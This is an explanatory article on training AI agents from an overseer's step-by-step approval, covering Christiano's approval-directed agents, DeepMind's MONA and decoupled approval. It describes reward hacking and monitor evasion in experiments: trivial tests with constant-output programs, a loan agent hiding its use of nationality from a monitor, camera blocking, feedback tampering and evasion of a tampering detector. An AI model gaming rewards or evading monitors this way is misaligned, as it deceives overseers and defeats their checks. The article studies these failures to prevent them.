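# Training agents on an overseer's approval of their intermediate steps

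## What it means to train an agent on approval

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as booking a trip or repairing software. The usual way to train one is to let it act, score the final result and strengthen whatever behaviour came before a high score. In approval training, an overseer instead rates each step by how good it looks, and the agent learns to produce steps that earn high ratings. The overseer may be a person, a group or another model. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed agents of this kind in his December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* because he worried about capable machines pursuing objectives of their own. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned a closely related idea into a training rule and tested it. It is much less clear whether approval can also shape what an agent stores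 in memory and how it encodes information internally.

### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

Suppose Hugh wants to sell his old car and has a program do it. The program writes an advertisement, answers messages from buyers, decides when to lower the price and eventually accepts an offer. In reinforcement learning (RL), each thing the program does is an action, and the situation it acts in is a state. The program chooses its actions using a policy, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a function giving the probability of each possible action in each state. After every action, the program meets a new state and receives a number, the reward. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to a terminal one, the standard definition that *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) restates. For the car, every reward might be zero except the last, which is the sale price.

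The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with a discount on later ones. Seen from the first action, that is

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first action and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a car that sells for £1,000 on the fifth action adds 0.9⁴ × 1,000, or about £656, to the return of the first. So the advertisement earns credit for a sale that happens weeks later. This is how a chess program learns to give up a piece now for a win later. It is also how Hugh's program would learn to leave the faulty gearbox out of the advertisement, if advertisements without it tend to end in better prices. Nobody has to understand why an action works for ordinary RL to reinforce it.

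Language models fit the same scheme. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. For a model that browses or runs code, it is often more convenient to count a whole reply as one action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that this kind of training relies more and more on sparse outcome rewards, which are computed only from the final result. But episodes have become very long. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If one bad tool call at turn 3 makes such a task fail, a method that spreads the final score evenly over the episode will also penalise dozens of correct actions. Engineers therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to want ratings of individual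 steps.

In deep RL the policy is a neural network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that backpropagation trains it, as in supervised learning. Backpropagation works from the network's output back towards its input to compute how a small change in each weight would alter that output. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make well-scored outputs more likely. Training is end-to-end when the final score drives the adjustment of every part of the system.

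End-to-end training also determines what the network's internal representations contain. Christiano's example in *Learning representations* is a network that captions images. It first encodes the scene in an internal form, then uses that form to predict how well a given sentence describes the picture. Gradient descent (the repeated small adjustment of weights) tunes the encoding and decoding together to improve the captions. No one specifies what the numbers in the encoding should represent, so they come to represent whatever helps with captioning. In the car program, some combination of internal numbers might come to track how desperate a buyer sounds, although Hugh never asked for that and would have no easy way of finding it.

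An internal code like this is one kind of intermediate output, meaning anything the agent produces before the final result. Other kinds include a draft of the advertisement, a plan for the week, a line of reasoning about a buyer, and a note saved for tomorrow. Under end-to-end training, an intermediate output is good only to the extent that it raises the final score.

### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano calls his agent Arthur and his overseer Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, defines V(a) as the extent to which the human operator would, on reflection, consider *a* a good action, and the agent picks *a* to maximise V(a). By contrast, a goal-directed agent has a utility function U over outcomes and picks the action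 whose predicted consequences score best under U.

In the car example, a goal-directed Arthur with the sale price as its goal predicts that an advertisement that doesn't mention the gearbox fault will bring in £300 more, and publishes it. If Arthur also predicts that Hugh would object, the highest-scoring plan may include hiding the advertisement from Hugh until the car is sold. An approval-directed Arthur instead predicts how Hugh would rate publishing an advertisement that omits the fault if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Assuming Hugh is reasonably honest, he would rate it low, and the extra £300 matters only if it would change his mind. He would presumably rate hiding the advertisement from him even lower.

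Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings, so Hugh does not have to rate every action himself. In the easiest version that Christiano describes, Arthur contains a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Arthur uses it to estimate the score between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In a harder version, Arthur must predict new ratings using only examples of past ones. Neural networks are much closer to this harder version, which Christiano said he felt less comfortable with. In 2014 he also doubted that a black-box search, which selects agents on their behaviour alone, would produce approval-directed agents. He later came to think that gradient descent could probably produce them.

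Arthur is still maximising something, so the objection that the danger has only moved is partly right, but whose judgement counts, and when, has changed. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, an essay that rejects most of Christiano's algorithms but defends this idea, draws the contrast using an earlier discussion by Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the output of a human evaluation does well by deceiving the human who will give it. If the human as he is now evaluates the plans instead, "brainwash the human" is just another plan, which he would rate badly.

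Using a person's ratings as the reward does not by itself make an agent approval-directed. Under ordinary RL, the agent would get credit for every later rating, so it would be rewarded for anything it does today that makes the overseer easier to please tomorrow. The rule that Farquhar and colleagues tested prevents this by crediting an action only with its own reward plus the overseer's forecast of its usefulness. Even then, as Christiano concedes in *Abstract approval-direction*, the actions shown to a human may be optimised so that merely looking at them distorts the human's judgement. He reports that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

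Approval can still take long-term consequences into account. Hugh may rate the honest advertisement highly because he expects it to spare him an angry buyer next month. But if he waits for the sale and rates the advertisement by the price, he is giving an outcome reward, and anything that raises the price will earn credit again, whether or not he understands it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on observing what the action led to. Christiano's original essay was less strict. It lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources Hugh might hypothetically use for his rating. The later rule excludes this, at least when the hindsight concerns the action being rated.

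### Why prefer it, and what it costs

Much of Christiano's case rests on the idea that judging an action is much easier than judging a future. Judging a whole future might require evaluating billions of years of history in worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. He argues that to rate an action well enough to guide an AI system, the overseer needs to know only what the system knows. In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. For an approval-directed agent to choose well, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the agent's evidence and at least as much time to think. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but the system could know a great deal, and a neural network stores what it knows in a form that no overseer can simply read.

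Training an agent on approval also requires the designer to settle less in advance. If someone builds a goal-directed agent with the wrong goal, the agent may never correct the mistake, because nothing is wrong when judged by that goal. Christiano has the same worry about more abstract parts of the design, such as the agent's theory of rational choice, its prior probabilities or its attitude to infinite quantities. The designer of an approval-directed agent does not have to fix any of these permanently. In an unforeseen case, the agent does what the overseer would most approve of, which can include repairing its own reasoning or replacing the overseer.

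Suppose the set-up is slightly wrong, and Hugh is apathetic and only skims what he rates. In Christiano's account, Arthur then makes little effort. The advertisement is dull, the replies are late, and Hugh soon notices. An agent with a misspecified goal, by contrast, has a motive to conceal the problem from the people who could fix it. This is a thought experiment, and its outcome depends on which faults Hugh overlooks. He might well miss the absent gearbox, in which case Arthur's behaviour would be dishonest as well as lazy. Even then, Arthur seems to gain nothing by going on to cover up the omission. Christiano allows for exceptions, for example when someone other than Hugh can enter ratings, and he thinks the version that learns from examples is especially prone to them.

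The last reason is that designers could start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both in parallel. Arthur might advise Hugh on how to be a better overseer, or might itself oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano expects this process to end well if the early overseers approve of the move to stronger ones and can recognise a real improvement, though neither condition is trivial to meet.

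However, he states a limit near the beginning of the original essay. The quality of Arthur's decisions is capped by "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if Hugh plays poorly. If Arthur could tell that an oddly worded advertisement would sell the car in a day, but Hugh would see only the odd wording, Arthur wouldn't use the advertisement.

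Christiano thinks one can raise the cap a long way. Hugh's rating is mostly hypothetical, so Arthur can aim at what Hugh would say after far more thought than is practical, with powerful computers and many assistants to help him. Hugh can also judge smaller steps, such as each of a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of the final move. If there are billions of such choices and he could think about each in depth, the whole system might play far better than he does. Even so, the first of the essay's "big concerns" is whether approval-directed agents can be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer. Christiano called himself cautiously optimistic, and how much capability the approach gives up is still in dispute.

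Christiano groups approval-directed agents with imitation learners and narrow value learners as act-based agents. An imitation learner does what the user would tell it to do, so it writes the advertisement Hugh would have asked for. A narrow value learner works out what Hugh wants out of the current task, such as a quick sale and no quarrel afterwards, and acts on that. Approval differs from imitation in that Hugh may recognise a good advertisement he could never have come up with. All three agents serve the user's short-term preferences, though these may be preferences he would form only after thinking. An online comment titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its network suggests without searching, and its short-term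 preference on reflection is the move it chooses after searching many continuations.

### Actions, reasoning and representations

So far Hugh has mostly been judging actions, which are the easiest things for an overseer to judge. He can see exactly what a reply to a buyer says, and he has some experience of what such replies lead to, though he can still misjudge one.

Hugh might instead judge written reasoning. Before replying, a language model may write that this buyer has missed two other cars and will probably pay the full price. Hugh can disapprove of that sentence even if the reply is harmless. But he cannot tell from the sentence whether it had any effect on the reply. The sentence is also an output of the network, so rating it rewards the network for writing sentences that Hugh likes.

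An internal representation is even harder to evaluate, because there is nothing to read. If the network has encoded the buyer's desperation, the encoding is a pattern across many numbers. Christiano would like approval to go "all the way down" to such encodings, so that the overseer rates the representation and training improves that rating instead of the final score. *Learning representations* names two obstacles. Human feedback is very expensive relative to the amount of data these methods use, and the human has to understand both the representation and the rationale for it. Christiano thinks the issue is most pressing when an agent keeps its representation as persistent state, meaning information it stores at one step and uses at later ones. The car program may save a code about a buyer on Monday that has no effect until Friday, when it determines which offer the program accepts. An overseer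 who rates only the acceptance never sees that code.

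## How a rating becomes a weight update

Once Hugh has rated a step, the training program has to turn his number into changes to the weights of a neural network. With language models it usually does this by a policy-gradient method, and Farquhar and colleagues used one for theirs. The program lets the policy pick an action, obtains a score for it, and computes how each weight would have to move to make the same action more likely next time. It then moves the weights a short way in that direction, and further if the score was high:

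new weights = old weights + α × score × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*. The gradient ∇ is the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and the learning rate α keeps each change small. The probabilities of the actions add to one, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely. Over many samples, an action becomes more likely only if it scores better than the alternatives, and adding the same amount to every score makes no difference on average.

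The formula leaves open what goes into the score, which is the only place MONA differs from ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues record whole episodes as usual, split each one into single-step pieces, add the overseer's approval to the reward for each piece (unless the reward already includes it), and pass the pieces to a standard policy-gradient program. Because each piece ends after one step, the program doesn't credit an action with later rewards.

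### What goes into the score

Ordinary RL credits the action at step t with everything that follows it:

ordinary RL: maximise E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗr_T]

The expression in square brackets is the return from step t, where T is the last step of the episode. E is the average over the ways the episode might go, given the policy and any randomness in the environment.

Myopic optimisation sets γ to zero, and all the later terms vanish:

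myopic: maximise rₜ

Hugh's car program would learn very little this way. Its reward is zero until the sale, so no advertisement would score better than any other. MONA fills the gap by splitting the reward into two parts:

MONA: maximise rᴵₜ + rᴬₜ

The instantaneous reward rᴵ is what the step earns immediately. The approval rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. For the advertisement, rᴵ is zero and rᴬ is Hugh's forecast of how much good the advertisement will do. A single rating can cover both, as it did in the experiments with language models.

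A MONA agent can therefore learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about this. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, MONA learns an equally good policy. If it equals the future reward that some expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because in every state it picks the step that would leave the expert best placed. Both results judge policies by the environment's own reward. If that reward is faulty, an overseer who forecasts it perfectly would approve of the first step of a hack, and MONA would learn the same hack as ordinary RL. MONA protects against hacks only to the extent that the overseer does not foresee the extra reward or does not approve of how the agent would get it.

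Between MONA and ordinary RL lies a family of rules that Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia. The score includes M rewards and then an approval for what lies beyond them:

M-step: maximise E[rᴵₜ + γrᴵₜ₊₁ + … (M rewards in all) + rᴬ for the last of these steps]

With M at 1 this is MONA, and with M as long as the episode it is ordinary RL. (This way of counting M follows the paper's implementation notes. The formula in its main text starts the count at a different point.) Lowering γ would also reduce the influence of later rewards, but only gradually. With γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away still counts for about a thousandth of its value, so a large enough reward could still change the agent's choice. Under M-step myopia, a reward beyond the horizon has no direct influence. It can still have some indirect influence when M exceeds 1, because training also shapes the agent's next few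 actions based on rewards further ahead, and those actions affect the score for the present one. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict but expect it to be milder than direct optimisation.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for hacking, but David Lindner, one of the MONA team, described a counterexample on the podcast AXRP. One path gives rewards of roughly +1, −10 and +100, and another gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the good path by luck, while one that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9 and takes the bad path. Lindner said the team found no assumptions they were happy with that would rule out such cases and yield a strong guarantee.

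### Thorough tests and trivial tests

In an invented two-step example, loosely modelled on the coding task in the MONA paper, an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer rates the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests that it passes. The agent can write thorough tests, which are hard to pass, or trivial ones.

| | Rating for the tests | Score for the program | Ordinary RL (γ = 1) | MONA, first step |
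|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary RL scores trivial tests higher than thorough ones, by 1.8 to 1.5, while MONA scores thorough tests higher, by 0.9 to 0.8. Suppose that a single weight controls the choice and that the agent starts by writing each kind of test half the time. In the simplest such policy, the average update to that weight is α × ¼ × (score for thorough − score for trivial). This is −0.075α under ordinary RL, which pushes the agent towards trivial tests, and +0.025α under MONA, which pushes it less strongly towards thorough ones. The program-writing step is updated from its own score, so a MONA agent still learns to write programs that pass the tests, whichever kind they are.

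With these numbers, lowering the discount factor γ makes ordinary RL switch to the thorough tests only if γ falls below 0.25, and a designer who cannot see the hack cannot know that threshold.

The trivial-test strategy is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. In a single-step hack, one undesired action gets a high reward directly. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step when the high return requires at least two of its steps together. In this case, trivial tests get no extra reward by themselves, and a lazy program fails if the tests are thorough. MONA targets multi-step hacks. As the example shows, it does not need an overseer who can detect the scheme, only one who likes the first step slightly less than the honest alternative.

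Now suppose the overseer checks only whether each test is correct, and rates both kinds 0.85. Ordinary RL still favours the trivial tests, by 1.85 to 1.45. MONA's average update is zero, so apart from random drift, the agent will keep writing whichever tests it was already inclined to write.

Filan objected to Lindner that if trivial tests earn the same rating as good ones, the outcome depends on the model's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others when the training signal does not distinguish them. He wasn't confident that this bias would favour thoroughness, since trivial tests are the shortest and in some sense the simplest to write. If real overseers often rated the preparations for a hack as highly as normal work, the outcome would depend heavily on what a model happened to try first.

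Lindner replied that a model would not begin by writing trivial tests, and that MONA would at least give it no incentive to start. His main answer was that the ratings in the experiment were not really equal. The rater was a language model instructed to check correctness, but he thinks it also rated fuller tests slightly higher. He thinks this fairly imitates a human overseer, who may be unable to judge a set of tests properly but will still find it odd if all ten are the same. The team never ran the version that rewards correctness alone.

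The missing experiment is more interesting given the rater's published instructions, which award a test one point if it is valid and correct, 0.3 if it is only one of these, and nothing otherwise. The rating is the average, so ten copies of one trivial but correct test should get full marks. Thorough tests might score lower, because they give the agent more chances to make mistakes. In one published transcript, a MONA agent tests whole sentences, which the ordinary agent doesn't attempt, and gets the capitalization wrong in some of them. So if MONA agents kept writing varied tests, something in the rater or in the model's prior habits, beyond the written rubric, probably helped. Lindner's explanation is plausible, but the published results don't show which of the two was responsible.

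### What the agent gains by influencing

Farquhar and colleagues also state the difference between the two rules as a theorem about incentives. They draw each setup as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. It has this incentive exactly when the diagram contains a path of arrows from the agent's action, through the quantity, to something that counts towards its score.

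Under ordinary RL, an action affects the current state and, through it, every later state in the episode. Each state has a reward, and all of these rewards count toward the agent's objective, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count, and later states don't affect them. The agent therefore has control incentives only over the current state, reward and approval.

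Under MONA, the car program would therefore gain nothing by flooding Hugh with messages on Monday so that he rated the rest of the week's work without reading it. It would still gain from wording Monday's message in a way that led Hugh to overrate it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves an incentive to manipulate the source of the current approval.

The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram already contains most of the assumptions, so the theorem holds only where the diagram is accurate. If the approval depends on how things turn out, the diagram is missing an arrow, and hacking did return in a version of the loan task described below in which the approval came from playing the decision out. The theorem also covers only what the training rewards, and a network trained myopically may still plan further ahead. Nor does it rule out accidents, since an action that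 deserves its approval may happen to set up a hack that the agent can then complete within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider stumbling on a hack much less dangerous than searching for one, which seems right as long as hacks are rare and take some effort to find.

### When the agent can reach the ratings

An agent can still tamper with the rating for its current step. Suppose the car program can either answer a buyer, which Hugh would rate 0.9, or open the file where his ratings arrive and add 5 to whatever he enters, which he would rate 0.2. If the program edits the file and Hugh then rates that action, the file shows 5.2. The update favours editing the file over answering the buyer by 5.2 to 0.9, and a myopic agent learns to tamper as readily as any other because the inflated rating arrives within the same step.

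*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy that builds on Christiano's essays. At each step the agent independently samples two actions from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the query. The rating changes only the query's probability. If the program edits the file half the time, the edit inflates the ratings of both possible queries equally often. On average the file shows 3.4 for answering the buyer and 2.7 for editing, which keeps the 0.7 gap in favour of answering that Hugh intended.

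The general proof follows the same reasoning. Write d(k) for the overseer's true rating of query k and c for the amount that tampering adds. The average update is then

E[(d(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[d(k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because the agent samples the query and the executed action separately, which makes c independent of k. The second factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so the changes to them cancel out. What remains is the update the agent would have received without tampering. Decoupling gives the same protection as having the overseer rate each proposed action before the agent carries it out, without making the agent wait for every rating.

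Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks encodes the numerical feedback the agent learns from. The agent can push the blocks and so change its own feedback. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, and can then stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampered if the displayed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

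| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

In Q-learning, the network learns to estimate the score of each action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Decoupling cut tampering by more than half with Q-learning and by two-thirds with policy gradients, where tampering fell to the rate of an agent whose feedback no block could alter. The figures average only two runs per method, but the two runs differed by less than 3 percentage points for every method except ordinary RL. Myopia probably explains much of the drop from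 78% to 18% or 26%, but the approval agents also received better feedback, from a network that Uesato and colleagues had already trained on the true rewards.

The agents' behaviour fits the theory. The agent with approval but no decoupling gathered apples as intended until its route took it past a block, threw the block to raise its score, and went back to the apples. It tampered when an opportunity arose but didn't look for one. The tampering detector worked less well. It caught every episode with tampering in recordings of an agent that had not trained against it, but when Uesato and colleagues used it as a penalty during training, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

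The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that the overseer's ratings are accurate enough that choosing the best-rated action at each step gives the best overall result. The second is that tampering adds the same amount to the rating whatever the query. An action that raises only the ratings of queries about itself would break the guarantee. For example, if the program could change the file so that only Hugh's ratings of file-editing went up, the 5 would no longer cancel out. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings and do not claim that REALab satisfies it, so the experiment is mild evidence that the method tolerates some violations.

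Each agent trained for roughly 100 million steps with a simulated overseer, far more steps than people could rate. Decoupling may also make a human overseer's job harder, because the overseer has to imagine the results of an action the agent did not take.

### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three small environments, each of which they designed to contain a multi-step hack. Both methods received the same ratings, so the comparison isolates the effect of crediting actions with later rewards.

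In test-driven development, the agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It reads a programming problem, writes ten tests, and then writes a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model rates the tests, and the program's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, minus a penalty for length. The team kept 500 of the 1,149 problems for evaluation and trained each method with ten random seeds. They told the agent that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Without this handicap, the MONA agent would have had nothing new to learn, because Gemini was already good at such problems, though the ordinary agent still learned to hack.

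After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that return a constant. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but it did much worse on a separate set of high-quality tests, on which the MONA agent improved steadily. Both agents tried the hack during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

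Two details of the set-up encouraged the hack. The rating for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program, so ordinary RL gave the agent little incentive to keep that rating high. The length penalty typically subtracted between 0.2 and 1.0 from a score whose maximum was 1, which gave one-line programs a large advantage. Both details are reasonable in an experiment that can test a remedy only if ordinary RL produces the hack. However, the results don't show how often such hacks would arise in a coding agent built to be useful, and Lindner himself describes the environments as unlike the way anyone would build one.

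The loan task models an agent that gets around a monitor. The same model reads a synthetic loan application and summarises the relevant facts, and a monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The agent then sees only its own summary and accepts or rejects the application. It earns +1 if its decision matches the label and −1 otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeds expenses) predicts the label 70% of the time and nationality predicts it 100% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

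Across five seeds, the MONA agent reached roughly that ceiling and the ordinary agent went well above it, although the monitor almost never penalized either. To check the cause, the team changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the label and everything else the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. So the ordinary agent's decisions depended on nationality, even though the monitor found almost no trace of it in the summaries.

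The monitor mattered less than one would expect. In one run the team accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the results were much the same, probably because the model already tended not to mention it. The MONA agent therefore stayed honest more because of the cut between the two steps than because of the content of the rating. Filan asked why the agent wrote summaries good enough to decide from when nothing in the ratings rewarded an informative summary. Lindner guessed that the agent could repeat most of the relevant facts, since the applications contain only five to ten and the summary has no length limit. He would expect performance to drop with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also rated how useful the summary was.

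The ordinary agent's hack also changed during training. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen copy of the model and had the copy make the decision. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps. Later, the agent did clearly better than the copy, so by then its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other.

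Camera Dropbox replaces the language model with a simple agent on a 4×4 grid, where longer plans take little compute to study. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, and the designers want exactly one box in the hole. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both boxes. The team based approval on the value of each position to a policy they had trained to push in a single box. Blocking the camera brings that policy no closer to its goal, so the move earns no extra approval.

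In this environment the team could vary the horizon M from 1 to 50 and compute the resulting behaviour exactly, without a neural network. At M = 1 the agent did as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few moves and eventually from all of them. In a variant where blocking the camera required two or three boxes, the agent stayed safe at longer horizons. MONA also tolerated considerable random noise in the approval. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, which fits the idea that the agent gets its competence from the approval and its safety from the short horizon.

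The contrast held for a neural network too. Over ten trials with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, ordinary training converged on the hack and MONA on the intended behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0.0% for MONA, taken from the released data without a full retraining. To test whether MONA agents avoid the hack only because they never find it, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a network that already hacked every time. In all three trials it unlearned the hack, in about the time it takes to learn the task from scratch. This is fairly direct evidence that the changed incentive is what prevents hacking, at least on a small grid.

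A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary RL to teach them to collude and take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored several ways of sharing their limits but always drifted back to ordinary bidding, as they did under MONA. The team suspects the training set-up was at fault. The result also shows that ordinary RL does not find every multi-step hack a designer can imagine, and in those cases there is no hack for MONA to prevent.

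### Hacks that fit inside one step

An agent can still hack its reward within a single step. In the coding task, an agent with good tests can still write a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer. This sometimes happened, and Lindner said it happened more under ordinary RL, though he could not explain why. The length penalty made it less common, since a program that lists every case is long. Similarly, a chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. The flattery is rewarded immediately, so a shorter horizon does not prevent it.

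How much MONA prevents therefore depends on what the designer counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending with a reward, or with a response from the environment that the agent could react to. A step could be one turn of dialogue or one request to a website. If the agent works for a day before anyone rates it, a day-long scheme is a single-step hack, and MONA does not protect against it. Very short steps are easier to judge but leave the agent less room to find good strategies of its own. Lindner advises choosing the longest step within which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible, but nobody knows how long that is for highly capable systems.

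The case for tolerating single-step hacks is practical. Lindner argues that a model has fewer ways to mislead the overseer in one step, while over many steps it can reach situations that people understand poorly, where they are more likely to trust the measured score. This is reasonable for the hard-coded program, which a reader can quickly spot, but less convincing for flattery, because people often don't notice when it influences them.

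By these definitions, some existing training is already close to MONA. Lindner points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of making a chatbot helpful, typically optimises one response at a time. Like MONA, process supervision has an overseer give feedback on the steps of a solution, but he says that developers now usually reward each step and optimise the sum of the rewards, which is ordinary RL with more frequent rewards. In both language-model experiments, agents trained with ordinary RL learned to hack even with a rating at every step.

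Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought it could reduce performance somewhat, and that those systems could do only limited harm. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and to consider MONA where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

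## How the overseer's judgement is produced

Every update rule described so far takes Hugh's rating as given. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano suggests that Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. In simple environments, Hugh can give the best action 1 and all the others 0. But Christiano also describes a case in which an overseer rates actions this way, is right about every one, and still gets a reckless agent.

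### The bridge

Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur puts the chance of a collapse at 1%, but believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose the alternative is a detour. If the bridge is sound, Hugh rates crossing 1 and the detour 0. If the bridge is about to fall, he does the reverse. Arthur can't tell which case applies, so the expected ratings are:

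crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

On Hugh's scale, driving into a river and wasting half an hour on a detour both score 0, while crossing earns a 1 at 99 out of every 100 such bridges. Arthur therefore crosses, and an agent that learned from past ratings would pick up the same habit.

One remedy is to make the ratings reflect the stakes. Christiano recommends a very bad rating for crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for being too cautious. For example, Hugh could rate a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.9 whether or not it was necessary, and a collapse −100:

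crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

detour: 0.9

Arthur now takes the detour, but this remedy is harder to apply if ratings must lie between 0 and 1, as the ratings for tests did in the MONA coding task. If Hugh rates a collapse 0 and a safe crossing 1, he must rate the detour above 0.99 for Arthur to take it. He would have to fit every sensible but slightly inconvenient action into the top hundredth of his scale. For a one-in-a-million risk, he would have to use the top millionth, and no human rater is that precise.

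The other remedy is to give a high rating to the action that was best given what Arthur could know. Hugh then rates crossing highly only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Otherwise he gives the detour 1 and crossing 0, even if he knows that the bridge will hold. The ratings don't need a fine scale, but Hugh has to ignore part of what he knows and have a fair idea of what Arthur knows. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that this is easier if he understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. The diamond example in *Abstract approval-direction* assumed an overseer who judges by the agent's evidence, whereas Hugh has more evidence than Arthur at the bridge. An overseer who knows less than the agent has a different and probably worse problem, which a later section covers.

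Hugh's exact ratings matter only because Arthur is uncertain what Hugh will say. If Arthur could predict Hugh perfectly, it would do whatever Hugh ranked highest, which is effectively following his instructions. Christiano would still have Hugh sometimes insist, when the stakes are high, that Arthur consult the real Hugh before acting. Otherwise, Arthur might ask only when it is unsure, and so fail to ask when it is confident but wrong.

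### Rating only what another program disputes

Hugh can't think this hard about everything an agent does. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a protocol that sends Hugh only a small fraction of the actions. It uses two learning programs, a proposer and a challenger. The proposer suggests an action, and in 99% of cases the system carries it out. In the remaining 1%, the challenger first decides whether to object. If it doesn't, the system carries out the action and the challenger scores 0. If it objects, the system holds the action back, and Hugh gives the proposer +1 or −1 for the suggestion and the challenger +1 or −1 for the objection. The proposer then makes a new suggestion.

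Suppose the car program takes 10,000 actions in a month. The challenger reviews about 100 of them, and if it objects to one in ten, Hugh rates 10 suggestions instead of 10,000. Unrated actions don't count as labelled training data, so both programs learn to choose as if their choices will be rated. The system never carries out an action while Hugh is judging it, so he has to go by how good it looks.

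The scores also determine when the challenger should object. If Hugh would uphold an objection with probability p, objecting earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, while staying silent earns 0. The challenger should therefore object whenever it estimates that p is above 1/2. If Hugh used his private knowledge of the bridge, he would uphold an objection to crossing only 1% of the time, and the challenger would learn never to object to crossing. Hugh therefore has to judge the suggestion by the odds the programs faced, as in the second remedy above.

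The proposer learns only from disputed suggestions. If the challenger never notices a certain kind of fault, Hugh never sees it, and training does nothing to remove it. Christiano lets Hugh call on any number of other agents built the same way to help him judge the disputed cases, and considers it critical that Hugh use them to look for faults.

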